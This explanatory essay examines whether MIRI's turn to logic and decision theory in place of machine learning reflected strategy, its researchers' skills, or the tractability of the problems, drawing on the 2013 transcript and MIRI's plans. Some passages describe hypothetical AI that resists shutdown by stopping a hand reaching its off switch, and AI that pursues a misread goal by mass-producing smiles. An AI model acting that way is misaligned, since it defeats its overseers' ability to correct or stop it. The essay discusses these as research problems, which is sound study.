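# Whether MIRI avoided machine learning by strategy or because its researchers were mathematicians

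## MIRI, its mathematical research programme and the dispute over its motives

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The founders wanted to create such an AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was wrong, and from about 2003 the institute worked on how to ensure that a very capable AI would pursue goals its makers found acceptable.

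From 2013, MIRI's researchers worked mainly on logic, probability and decision theory (the study of what a rational agent should choose, including when others can predict or copy it). They did little work on machine learning, although most of the AI field was moving to it in those years. MIRI's defenders say this was a reasoned bet about what safe AI would need. Its critics think the researchers chose mathematics because they were mathematicians and came up with the reasons later.

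### From outreach to mathematics

Before 2013 the institute spent much of its effort on publicity. It ran rationality training, wrote explanatory papers and held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. Then it changed its name, spun the training out into a separate organisation and passed the conference to Singularity University. In *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, MIRI (2013) announced less outreach and a shift to "Friendly AI math research", using "Friendly AI" to mean a self-improving AI with humane values. Its reasons included its head start in the subject and the hope of interesting academic mathematicians.

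Luke Muehlhauser ran the institute through this change. According to MIRI's *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015), the board made him executive director in 2011, and he left for the charity evaluator GiveWell in June 2015. His successor was Nate Soares, who had been doing research at MIRI for about a year. Yudkowsky's influence did not depend on that office. When MIRI made him chair of its board in 2023, it said the title reflected the weight his views already had in its strategy.

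MIRI was tiny. The research workshops it planned for 2013 were to have four to eight participants and cost about $5,000 each. By 2015 it was spending $1.65 million a year, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that examined MIRI closely in 2016. Soares told Open Philanthropy that a budget of $3–4 million would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones, so MIRI presumably had fewer at the time. With so few people, its choice of problems largely defined the institute.

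### What avoiding machine learning meant

Machine learning means building AI systems by fitting them to data instead of writing their rules by hand. To sort photographs of cats from other photographs, a programmer takes a program with many adjustable numbers, runs it on labelled photographs, and uses a training procedure to adjust the numbers gradually until the answers are mostly right. Deep learning does this with large neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps, and the training procedure is usually gradient descent. The finished network may work very well, but nobody wrote the rules it follows, and they are hard to work out from the numbers.

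MIRI chose its problems by a test that excluded most of this work. *MIRI's Approach* (2015) proposed looking for problems that would remain unsolved even if they were made much easier. For example, nobody knows how to program even a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. The program would need a model of the world in which it could find carbon atoms and count the bonds between them, even after it had revised its physics. By contrast, people know how to solve computer vision in principle. Given a box that displays scenes and questions about them, scores the answers and cannot be broken open, a program with unlimited computing power could try every possible hypothesis about the box and keep the ones that fit. The open question is how to solve vision with limited computing power. Much of machine learning consists of questions like that one, and MIRI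 left them to others.

What remained went into a research agenda that MIRI published in December 2014. The programme has gone by the name agent foundations since 2016, when MIRI retitled the agenda to tell it apart from a newer one. Its core is highly reliable agent design, under which Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, listed four topics:

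- realistic world-models, or how an agent should learn about a world that it is itself a part of;
- decision theory;
- logical uncertainty, or how confident to be in a mathematical claim one has not had time to prove;
- Vingean reflection, or how to reason about an agent cleverer than oneself (after the novelist Vernor Vinge).

They also included corrigibility, meaning the design of agents that do not resist correction, and the problem of getting a machine to learn what to value. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial to reliable software, because many people were already working on it. They also wanted problems that someone could make progress on immediately.

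MIRI avoided building trained networks and running experiments on them, but it was willing to do the mathematics of learning. It gave Open Philanthropy five results from 2015 and 2016 as especially noteworthy. Four concerned logical uncertainty, and one concerned programs that reason about programs like themselves. The title of one of the logical uncertainty papers, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, would fit in a journal of learning theory.

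### A decision problem with a predictor

Two examples illustrate the work. The older is Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have argued over since 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe it in *Functional Decision Theory*. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before leaving, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she expected you to take only that box.

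Under causal decision theory, you weigh only what your act will cause. Your act cannot change what is already in the box, and whatever is there, taking both leaves you $1,000 better off. So you take both, and because the predictor has usually foreseen this, you usually leave with $1,000. Under evidential decision theory, you choose the act you would be happiest to learn you had chosen, which is taking one box. If the predictor is 99% accurate both for people who take one box and for people who take both, the first group averages $990,000 and the second $11,000.

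Evidential decision theory does well on this problem but badly on others. Suppose smoking does no harm, but a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Refraining would be evidence that you don't have the lesion but wouldn't protect you from it, yet a follower of evidential decision theory refrains. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted one rule that recommends both taking the single box and smoking. Their functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would be best. The predictor has, in effect, run your function in advance, so her forecast and your choice agree for the same reason that two calculators adding the same numbers agree. The lesion doesn't depend on your function's output, so the theory recommends smoking. Many philosophers still hold that taking both boxes is rational and that the problem rewards irrational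 people.

This matters for AI because a program can be copied and its code can be read. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) considered a program playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; a lone defector gets 3 and the other player nothing. If the copy cooperates with some fixed probability p, a causal reasoner expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting. It therefore defects, as does its copy, and each gets 1 instead of 2. Cooperating also does better against an inexact copy that makes the same choice nine times in ten, since it averages 1.8 and defecting averages 1.2. Soares and Fallenstein thought an AI could face a similar situation with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to guess what it will do.

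### The Löbian obstacle

The other example comes from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), a draft of some 20,000 words aimed at mathematicians. It concerns an agent that acts only on proofs, and whether such an agent can approve of a successor built like itself. The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take a formal proof system T, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem, in one line:

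*If T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can already prove P.*

Suppose agent A takes an action only when it has proved in T that the action is safe. A is deciding whether to switch on B, an exact copy that follows the same rule with the same T.

1. A cannot check B's future actions one by one, because B will meet situations that A has not foreseen. A needs a general argument that covers them all.
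2. The obvious argument runs: B will do a thing only if T proves the thing safe; whatever T proves is true; therefore whatever B does will be safe.
3. A accepts only what it can prove in T. So it has to prove in T, for every action x, the statement "if T proves that x is safe, then x is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove that statement about x only if T can already prove that x is safe.
5. To get the statement for every x, then, T would have to prove every action safe, the disastrous ones included. If T is sound it does no such thing, the general argument fails, and A cannot approve B.

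A would have the same trouble approving its own future self, so the fault is not in B. A could vouch for a successor that used a strictly weaker proof system, as the essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* explains, but that successor's own successor would need an even weaker one, and so on. Loosening the rules can also cause a different problem. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) showed in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that a careless fix can let an agent put off an important task forever, because each version expects a later one to do it.

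Trained neural networks do not act on proofs, so the relevance of this work to them is not obvious. In a technical report for MIRI, Patrick LaVictoire addressed why the institute concentrated so heavily on logic. His short answer, in the introduction printed in MIRI's *New report* (2015), was that Löb's theorem illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world. Soares and Fallenstein conceded in the agenda that the obstacle might look like an artefact of formal logic, but argued that many such difficulties carry over to early systems of probabilistic logic. That claim was disputable even then. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, though he did not show that such agents can trust their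 successors.

### Two explanations of the choice

The strategy explanation is that MIRI avoided machine learning because it judged that route unlikely to yield safe AI. On this account, MIRI reasoned that trial and error works well when failures do little harm, but that a failure by a machine far more capable than its makers might leave no chance to try again. Testing could not rule out such a failure, because a powerful search process finds solutions its designers never thought to test for. In 2002, for example, a genetic algorithm set to evolve an oscillating circuit turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio and amplified the signal from a nearby computer. Confidence in a system therefore had to rest on understanding why it worked, and deep learning was producing systems that worked without anyone understanding why. The missing theory could take decades to develop. Claude Shannon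 explained in 1950 how a machine could in principle play perfect chess, but it took some forty-six years for a machine to beat the world champion. Thousands of people were already making neural networks more capable and almost nobody was working on the theory, so a handful of researchers would do the most good by working on the theory. In 2018, explaining why it was not trying to make existing systems more robust, MIRI wrote that even after great progress of that kind, an advanced AI built on similar principles "would still be too opaque to align in practice".

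That last sentence is blunter than what MIRI had published earlier. In 2015 MIRI said that work on its research problems would be useful however the eventual machines were designed, which supports doing theory more strongly than it supports avoiding neural networks.

Critics attribute MIRI's choice of topics to its members' training and their distance from machine learning. On this view, people who were good at proofs faced a vague and enormous problem and worked on the parts they could prove things about. They had few colleagues in machine learning to draw them towards it, and the argument about opacity came later, as a justification for what they were already doing. MIRI's descriptions of itself lend this some support. It wrote in 2015 that it selected researchers for proficiency in mathematics and computer science, and in 2018 that it had previously known how to speed up its research only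 with a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". But an institute that had settled on mathematics for good reasons would have hired the same people. Open Philanthropy's staff came close to the critics' view when they warned that MIRI might have "less of a comparative advantage" in work closer to standard machine learning. However, they were doubting how well MIRI would do in future, and did not try to explain its earlier choice.

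Why MIRI made the choice is a separate question from whether the choice was right. A logician might take up logic for love of it and turn out to have worked on exactly what was needed. A careful strategist might weigh everything known in 2013 and bet wrong. The later success of deep learning, or a poor verdict on MIRI's theorems, therefore counts for little in deciding what moved its researchers at the time. For that one has to look at what they wrote, whom they hired and what they did when circumstances changed, and the main changes of direction came in this order:

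- 2013: MIRI cuts back its outreach and makes mathematical research its priority.
- 2014: On 23 December it publishes its first technical agenda, the later agent foundations agenda, with six supporting papers, as MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) records.
- 2016: It adds a second agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (the AAMLS agenda), which MIRI's *New paper* (2016) expected to take about half of its research time.
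- 2018: It describes new research directions, begun the year before, that include a search for an alternative to gradient descent, and it invites software engineers to apply.
- 2023: It turns mainly to policy and public communication. Malo Bourgon becomes chief executive and Soares president.

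## How a choice made by strategy could be told from one led by skills

Even if the critics are right that skills explain MIRI's choice, it may have been a good plan, because people often do the most good by working on what they already know. The economic idea of comparative advantage helps to identify when this is true. A team has a comparative advantage in a kind of work if it would give up less other work to do it than someone else would.

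### When logicians should do logic

In an example with invented numbers, a team of logicians can produce either 10 units of foundational work or 2 units of machine learning safety work in a year. A machine learning team can produce either 3 units of foundational work or 9 of machine learning safety work. For each unit of machine learning safety work, the logicians give up 5 units of foundational work (10 ÷ 2), while the machine learning team gives up a third of a unit (3 ÷ 9).

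The logicians can produce either 10 units of foundational work or 2 units of machine learning safety work a year, so they should switch only if a machine learning unit is worth more than 5 foundational units. If it is worth 3, they should still do logic, because switching would contribute the equivalent of only 6 foundational units a year instead of 10.

The conclusion would be the same even if the machine learning team were better at both kinds of work. If it could produce either 12 foundational units or 36 machine learning units, it would produce more foundational work than the logicians could. But it would give up 3 machine learning units for each foundational unit, while the logicians give up only a fifth of one.

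In its strategy for 2013, MIRI claimed a comparative advantage in Friendly AI research, on the grounds that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side and that MIRI had become a hub for the work. Those are reasons to think MIRI was good at this research, but a comparative advantage also depends on what MIRI gave up to do it. The alternative it considered was strategy research, such as how AI might develop and which interventions looked promising. It did not compare itself with anyone in machine learning.

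The defence from comparative advantage also assumes that the team is fixed. That is roughly right for one logician, but an institute with money to spend can choose whom to hire. Suppose the two teams in the example cost the same to hire. Another team of logicians adds 10 and a machine learning team adds 9v, so the logicians are the better hire only if v is less than 10/9, or about 1.1. If v is between 1.1 and 5, the logicians already on staff should keep working on logic, but the next hires should be machine learning researchers. An institute in that position can't use comparative advantage to justify hiring more logicians.

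People can also retrain. If the logicians spent two years studying machine learning, produced nothing in that time and then managed 6 units a year, they would have 48 units after ten years, against 100 foundational units if they had not switched. They should then switch if v is more than about 2.1, and the threshold is lower over a longer period. MIRI thought the missing theory might take decades, and the further ahead it was planning, the weaker a reason its initial lack of skill was for not switching.

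The question is then why MIRI sought logicians. In 2013 it asked its readers to send it "smart, productive mathematicians". If it did this because it believed v was low, meaning that foundational work was worth about as much as machine learning work or more, the choice was strategic. But it may have been unable to attract good machine learning researchers, or to tell them from poor ones. That would be a sensible reason to hire more logicians, but it would come from the skills and contacts MIRI happened to have.

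A version of this question came up in October 2013, when MIRI's leaders met three critics to argue about its strategy. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript. Muehlhauser said that technical work attracted very intelligent people more easily than strategy research did. Jacob Steinhardt, then a computer science graduate student at Stanford, thought this oversimplified. He said that people have different relevant skills, and that "I'm not sure mathematicians have the optimal skillset for this".

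### Problems precise enough to hand over

Yudkowsky gave a third explanation in the same conversation. He valued the Löbian obstacle, the trouble a proof-based agent has in trusting a successor like itself, because it was a problem others could work on: "It's crisp and mathy, and people can work on it." He found it extremely difficult to split off any part of the larger problem for others, so he considered one that did split off precious. Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI cared about the obstacle because the builders of a safe AI would have to overcome it. Yudkowsky said he kept encountering this misunderstanding, and that the eventual theory of AI might take a route on which the obstacle never arose.

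This is the tractability explanation, in which MIRI chose problems precise enough that newcomers could work on them and people could recognise errors. It differs from the strategy explanation because a problem can be precise without being one that safe AI depends on. It differs from the skills explanation because precision is a property of the problem, not the researcher. Yudkowsky's remark still leaves a role for strategy, because he wanted to make a start on "reflectivity", a system's ability to reason about and change itself, which he thought was important. MIRI seems to have chosen the subject for strategic reasons and the particular problem within it because it was tractable.

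Later in the conversation, Yudkowsky proposed a problem that was not yet crisp, which was to design an agent with no incentive to get rid of its own off switch. Steinhardt suggested a formal version, a program that reads a 0 or a 1 at intervals and stops when it reads a 1. Yudkowsky objected that this was a property of the machine running the mind, and that the mind would build itself another machine as soon as it could. Steinhardt then tried an agent that pursues its goal as well as it can while always obeying the signal. Yudkowsky replied that such an agent would put out a hand to stop you from reaching the button, and Steinhardt agreed. They never found a formal statement that satisfied them both. MIRI still added the topic to its agenda fourteen months later, under the name of corrigibility, so it can't have applied the test very strictly.

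MIRI used precision to recruit mathematicians and to catch mistakes. In its 2013 strategy, MIRI divided the open questions into "philosophy problems", which nobody yet knew how to state clearly, and "math problems", which a mathematician with the right background could grasp quickly and enjoy without caring about AI. It gave the example of the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers, who had commented on a draft result within hours of its appearing on MIRI's blog. Precision also helps with catching mistakes, because a gap is easier to point to in a proof than in an informal argument. Yudkowsky complained in the 2013 conversation that people invented schemes for safe AI without asking, as someone in computer security would, how they might fail. In 2015 MIRI wrote that without a formal understanding of a problem, researchers may miss holes in their reasoning and be unable to tell whether they are making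 progress.

Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, thought MIRI only had to describe a problem in plain English for others to help, because academics know how to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky answered that such people were rare and that MIRI had to get a problem 50% or 80% solved before handing it over, according to a summary published by MIRI (2014) and approved by all the participants. If Steinhardt and Amodei were right, MIRI had less need to restrict itself to crisp problems than it thought.

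A further difficulty is that whether a problem is tractable depends on who is working on it. In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein called a problem tractable if it was concrete and allowed immediate progress. Many machine learning problems meet that standard, since researchers can run the code and see what happens. The following year MIRI used a narrower definition, which covered only problems on which "we can do productive mathematical research" immediately. A problem that calls for experiments on neural networks is not tractable by that definition, however clear the results would be, so explaining MIRI's choice by tractability is almost the same as explaining it by its researchers' skills.

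During the conversation, Steinhardt mentioned a fairly precise machine learning problem in which a program infers from a person's driving what the driver wants, for example smooth road over bumpy road and any road over none. Yudkowsky was unimpressed because the programmers had sorted the road surfaces into types beforehand, so the program never had to form a concept of its own. He also expected commercial developers to make progress with goals of that sort. Both objections are strategic. Tractability can explain why MIRI took up the Löbian obstacle and put off the nature of human values, but it can't by itself explain why MIRI passed over machine learning.

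### What each explanation predicts

If each explanation were the whole truth, the record ought to look like this:

| | Strategy explanation | Skills explanation | Tractability explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in which agenda and staff appeared | MIRI makes the case for foundations, then looks for people who can do the work | The mathematicians are there first, and the agenda describes what they were already doing | Topics join the agenda as someone finds a precise way to state them |
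| Reasons written down at the time | MIRI considers machine learning as an option and explains why it would not lead to safe AI | MIRI writes about mathematical talent and its own strengths, and hardly mentions machine learning | MIRI writes about precision and what others can start on, and admits that a chosen problem may not matter in itself |
| What happens when different people join | The topics stay the same and the newcomers work on them | The topics move towards the newcomers' training | The topics change when someone states a new problem precisely, whatever their training |
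| How individuals respond to new evidence about deep learning | They move if they think it answers the worry about opacity, and their training makes little difference | People with machine learning experience move, and mathematicians stay | They move once trained networks offer precise problems to work on |

When researchers with different skills join MIRI, the staff changes while the problem of making AI safe stays the same, which is the closest thing here to an experiment. But an institute that changes its strategy will recruit for the new one, so topics and staff would change together under either explanation. Knowing which changed first helps tell the two apart.

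Written reasons also need careful reading, because someone writing for donors has a motive to make a choice sound principled. MIRI's strategy for 2013 ended with an appeal for mathematicians and money, and *MIRI's Approach* was part of a series of posts for a summer fundraiser. Reasons also differed within MIRI. Muehlhauser told the critics that his own were spread over more considerations than Yudkowsky's, including the interest that technical work drew from universities.

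A finding helps to decide between the explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose, again with invented figures, that hiring a machine learning researcher would have an 80% chance of changing MIRI's topics if the skills explanation is true and a 40% chance if the strategy explanation is true. Seeing the topics change after such a hire would then double the odds in favour of skills. If the chance were 80% under both explanations, the change would not affect the odds.

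Much of the evidence people cite in this dispute doesn't help settle it. MIRI employed mathematicians who proved theorems and published little about training networks, but that would be true whether MIRI was following a plan, its members' habits or the precision of the problems. The researchers' sincerity doesn't settle the question either, since people who drift into a subject usually come to believe in it. MIRI's description of its problems as tractable doesn't help because a strategist wants problems that work can solve, and a mathematician is likely to find mathematical ones the most promising.

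### What it costs scientists to change topic

Most scientists stay fairly close to their earlier work, which makes the skills explanation plausible even without evidence about MIRI. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill and co-authors, Nature, 2025) measured how far new research departs from its authors' previous work and found that its impact falls as the distance grows. According to *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026), Hill and co-authors attribute this partly to researchers leaving behind expertise, reputation and professional contacts in their old field. The 2026 paper also cites earlier studies in which scientists tended to avoid large moves even when substantial grants were available for a particular topic.

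The cause of the pivot penalty is debatable. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of the working-paper version praised the data but thought the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain some of the result. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals instead of fields in the analysis.

*Become a better you* (2021) compares scientists' later papers with their own earlier ones and finds that the scientists who changed direction most had the largest average gains in citations. This is only a correlation, possibly because some of them moved to a "hot" field where every paper collects more citations, as the paper notes. Still, it suggests that changing topic need not hurt a career in the long run.

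A young mathematician wondering whether to learn machine learning has less to leave behind than an established scientist, so the study of early-career moves is closer to that case. Xiang, David and colleagues examined 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one large American university between 2013 and 2023. They used the wording of published abstracts to measure the distance between the field of each applicant's last degree and the field of the programme. The two fields differed in 38.5% of the applications. After allowing for grades, test scores, the applicant's previous university and other characteristics, they found that an average-sized move lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. A drop of 0.06 in an applicant's grade average, on a four-point scale, had about the same effect.

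Among the students who enrolled, an average-sized change of field was associated with a 10.7% lower rate of graduating at any given time. Publication and citation counts did not differ significantly. Xiang and colleagues warn that the true disadvantage may be larger, because an admissions committee had already selected these students, and that they can't show that changing field caused the slower graduation. Still, these results provide no evidence that young researchers face a lasting handicap as large as the one in the invented example, where the logicians produced 2 units of machine learning work and the specialists produced 9.

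The same study bears on the other half of the skills explanation, MIRI's distance from machine learning researchers. Applicants with a referee in the new field seemed to avoid about three quarters of the admission penalty, though the difference was statistically significant only on the two alternative measures of distance, not on the main one. If the difference is real, contacts in a field make it much easier to enter, and a group without them may stay out even if its members could do the work.

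Research of this kind can't show whether a choice was led by skills or made by strategy. It gives some reason to expect that mathematicians will keep doing mathematics, but a mathematician who knows that changing fields is hard also has a strategic reason to stay.

### Motives and arguments

Even if MIRI's argument from opacity is good, it may not be why MIRI avoided machine learning. People look for reasons for what they're already doing, and sometimes find good ones. A reason written down before the choice is better evidence of motive than one that appeared afterwards, even if the later one is more convincing.

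The opposite mistake is the genetic fallacy, rejecting a claim because of how someone came to hold it. The researchers' tastes have no bearing on whether anyone can understand a large neural network well enough to trust it.

Motives matter when a claim has to be taken on trust. In 2013 nobody could check whether trained networks would still be opaque when machines became more capable than people, so an outsider who couldn't judge that forecast on its merits had to consider who was making it. A logician who predicts that safe AI will need logic is less persuasive than a machine learning researcher who predicts the same thing even though it hurts their own career. The same applies to critics. Steinhardt, who worked on AI himself, thought in 2013 that statistical methods could be very robust and that logical ones were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI, which is roughly what one would expect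 from someone with his training.

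## Planning documents and recorded conversations from 2013 and 2014

MIRI settled on mathematics between January and March 2013, after spending dozens of hours on planning and getting advice from more than twenty outsiders. The evidence of its reasons from 2013 and 2014 consists of two published plans, an interview, a long online discussion and the transcript of the October 2013 meeting with its critics. Nobody involved knew then how far deep learning would go, so they could not have shaped their reasons to fit its later success.

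### What MIRI compared mathematics with

In its April 2013 plan, MIRI considered its other options and explained why it would do less of each. It thought that more publicity might achieve little, and that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a new centre at Cambridge could provide publicity with famous universities behind them. MIRI could easily pay people to write explanatory papers, but it thought there were nearly enough already, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence on the way.

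MIRI thought strategy research was very valuable when done well, and one staff researcher, Carl Shulman, was going to spend nearly all of 2013 on it, but it got only a minority of the research budget. Good strategy research was hard to buy because few people knew the subject well enough and much of the existing analysis was unpublished. MIRI also claimed a comparative advantage in Friendly AI research, and it expected academics to take up mathematics more readily because strategy research on AI was speculative, crossed several disciplines and rested on assumptions that many researchers rejected. It also put mathematics ahead of philosophy, because good philosophy was hard to buy and mathematics attracted academic attention more easily.

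These reasons mostly concern what MIRI could do with its money and contacts. MIRI did not argue that safe AI needs mathematical foundations. The closest it came was hoping that the philosophical questions would eventually become mathematical ones, as questions about information did when Claude Shannon defined it in 1948. MIRI did not mention machine learning in the plan, even to reject it.

That omission counts moderately against the strategy explanation. MIRI was choosing between kinds of activity, and there was hardly any machine learning research on safety for it to join. When Yudkowsky asked in October who was working on how an AI could acquire the right goals, Steinhardt, who knew the field, couldn't name anyone. The omission also weakens the critics' case. If MIRI was presenting a taste for mathematics as a principle, it had an obvious reason to include that principle in a plan that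 ended by asking for money, but it didn't.

The timing fits the skills explanation better. MIRI held its first research workshop in November 2012, with four participants, and found it "surprisingly productive". They devised a probabilistic logic that partly escaped Alfred Tarski's theorem that a formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. The planning that put mathematics first began about two months later, so MIRI was already working with mathematicians before it chose that strategy. MIRI would have said that it was testing an idea cheaply before spending more on it, which was also its stated policy on hiring. But a workshop of mathematicians can only show whether mathematicians make progress on mathematics, and MIRI described no similar trial with machine learning researchers.

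### Building safety in from the start

The missing principle appears in the transcript of a meeting on 27 October 2013. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of GiveWell, called the meeting because he, Steinhardt and Amodei kept telling one another that MIRI had a bad strategy. MIRI edited and paraphrased the 62-page transcript for clarity and privacy, so not much should rest on the exact wording. GiveWell also advised donors, so Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had a motive to make a good case. Still, the transcript is the least rehearsed evidence from the period, and MIRI left in several remarks that don't flatter its leaders.

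Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of going to an AI project thirty years later with results that would make its machine safe. The project would have to have worked with safety in mind "from the ground up". He knew of no technique that could turn a powerful system made of arbitrary parts into a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software, where engineers choose a design whose behaviour they can guarantee, even if another design would do the job with less effort. He said the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and that anyone who thought about safety from the beginning would build something very different.

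This is the clearest support from 2013 for the strategy explanation. Muehlhauser thought machine learning would probably reach AGI before other approaches, and he was worried about the kind of AGI it would produce.

His worry rested on the limits of testing. Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky didn't trust statistical guarantees, but Yudkowsky said he trusted them for the cases they covered. If a thousand independent trials from the same barrel have gone well, the next one has less than a one in a thousand chance of going wrong. But a machine that becomes superintelligent is no longer drawing from that barrel. Suppose an AI is supposed to make people happy, and at first it can only make them smile. It passes ten thousand tests, then becomes powerful enough to manufacture smiling faces directly and fills the world with them.

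Steinhardt and Amodei found this machine implausible because they thought an AI with such a crude understanding of people would break down long before it was dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between happiness and a smile perfectly well, but its programmers had misunderstood which of the two it was pursuing. He added that the less they could see of its internal workings, the more likely they were to miss this mistake. For example, they might know that it had recognised the last thousand cats without being able to say why.

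Yudkowsky was already arguing from opacity in October 2013, five years before MIRI's blunt statement of 2018, although the transcript dates from some months after the decision. Later in the meeting he said that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency had proved easier. Amodei called that the "linchpin" of their disagreement.

Yudkowsky was much less hostile to machine learning as a component. Amodei asked him to imagine that Google had built a broad visual system by statistical methods, such as a neural network, and asked whether he would put it inside a Friendly AI. He was basically happy to, as long as it formed beliefs about the world and didn't choose actions. He was nervous about the parts of a system that govern how it changes itself, and about algorithms of the time running on a computer the size of the moon. He thought a Friendly design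 would have places for learned components, but that nobody could take a finished conglomerate of components and add a Friendly design on top. This is a stronger reason to reject machine learning as the plan for a whole AI than to leave the subject alone, since by Yudkowsky's account a safe AI might contain a good deal of it.

Steinhardt thought the choice was a matter of degree. The more technical work people do on safety, the later in development they can add it. Building it in from the start needs the least technical work but the most outreach, because every developer has to be persuaded early. On that view, MIRI was making a mistake by insisting on safety from the start while cutting its outreach. MIRI would have answered that others were now doing the outreach. Yudkowsky in any case wanted to gather people who would do the research themselves, with less focus on influencing others.

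### What Yudkowsky thought had happened to neural networks

Yudkowsky complained that AI researchers look first for something that works and only afterwards try to understand it. He recalled a time when people were enthusiastic about neural networks because nobody understood them. When Steinhardt said that neural networks were still around, Yudkowsky asked, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him that they were the hottest thing in the field.

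Yudkowsky then distinguished the older networks from deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network. He said that researchers could look at the intermediate nodes of a deep belief network to see what categories it was forming, and that people now liked methods with theoretical justifications and transparent internals. Steinhardt thought deep belief networks were just rebranded neural networks, but he agreed that tastes had changed. In the autumn of 2012, a year before this conversation, a deep network trained by gradient descent had won the best-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

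The exchange is a problem for the usual version of the strategy explanation, in which MIRI worked on theory because deep learning was opaque. Yudkowsky can hardly have reasoned like that in early 2013 if he believed in October that neural networks had lost and that the field was becoming more transparent. The strategy explanation can still hold if it rests on his broader argument, which applied to any system whose makers relied on test results. But he was plainly not following machine learning closely if a graduate student had to tell him what was popular in it.

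He had expressed a similar attitude in June, in the comments under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the paper on the Löbian obstacle. In a reply that is evidently his, he discussed the idea that a Friendly AI might have nothing to do with decision theory or a utility function, which is a numerical score for outcomes that the machine tries to raise. He called the idea visibly stupid and thought people might get it from popular books "extolling the wonderful chaos of neural networks".

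In the same discussion, a graduate student in machine learning wrote that most research in the field was "neither relevant to, nor trying to be relevant to" general AI, and that Yudkowsky and his main critic in the thread both seemed to agree. So someone could pass over machine learning in 2013 without having a mathematician's bias. The student didn't share MIRI's enthusiasm for logic, and expected others to solve most of its problems as a side effect of more basic work. He still thought it reasonable for MIRI to continue, because he believed science does well when researchers with different intuitions follow different programmes.

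### Why the Löbian obstacle came first

MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013) sets out MIRI's argument for caring about proofs. Fallenstein, a mathematics graduate then modelling human and animal behaviour at Bristol University, had attended two MIRI workshops. Fallenstein argued that a self-improving AI might rewrite itself billions of times, and one bad rewrite could spoil its goals permanently. If each rewrite carried an independent risk of one in a million, a billion rewrites would produce about a thousand failures. If the risk were one in 100 billion, the total risk over a billion rewrites would be about 1%.

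No experiment can show that a risk is that small, especially when it depends on how an AI will behave once it is far more powerful than anything the experimenter can simulate. The only way Fallenstein knew to become that confident was to have a computer check a formal proof.

Steinhardt preferred to attack the problem with a martingale, a tool from probability theory. The risks need not be independent, he pointed out, so one could try to design a process in which every step towards failure is balanced by a chance of a step away from it. Fallenstein worked out in the June discussion what this would give:

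1. Let X measure how well things are going, from 0 (a catastrophe that nobody can undo) to 1.
2. Suppose X starts at 0.99 and each rewrite leaves it, on average, no lower than before. Its expected value is then at least 0.99 at every later time.
3. X is never more than 1, so its expected value can't exceed the probability that it is above 0.
4. That probability is therefore at least 0.99, however many rewrites there are.

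The result is as strong as anyone could want, but Fallenstein thought it mostly restated the goal, because it doesn't show how to build a machine for which step 2 holds. Steinhardt thought the restatement was useful because it suggested approaches, such as letting the AI take a risk only when it expects to learn something that will reduce later risks. MIRI's concern with self-modification makes sense whether one relies on proof or probability. It is less clear which of the two to choose. Fallenstein, a mathematics graduate working on logic, favoured proof, while Steinhardt, a machine learning student, favoured probability, which is roughly what the skills explanation predicts.

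Muehlhauser, who conducted the interview, raised machine learning himself. He said AI scientists knew that AI based on logic was "generally far less capable" than AI that used machine learning, and asked whether only a small core of the future machine would be logical. Fallenstein expected the machine to use logic for reasoning about its own code and other methods for nearly everything else, perhaps including machine learning to process images. But Fallenstein also expected it to prove theorems about all of its parts, for instance that an image-processing algorithm always finishes within a certain number of steps. This surprised Muehlhauser, because formal verification scales badly and takes a lot of human labour. Fallenstein expected a machine cleverer than people to be better at it and not to find it tedious.

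Within four months of a plan that ignored machine learning, MIRI's director was publicly discussing machine learning's superiority and asking how logic could still matter, which favours the strategy explanation. Fallenstein acknowledged that anyone who wanted to avoid a dead end would pick a problem closer to existing knowledge, but argued that if researchers waited until they understood how general AI would work, they might not have enough time left.

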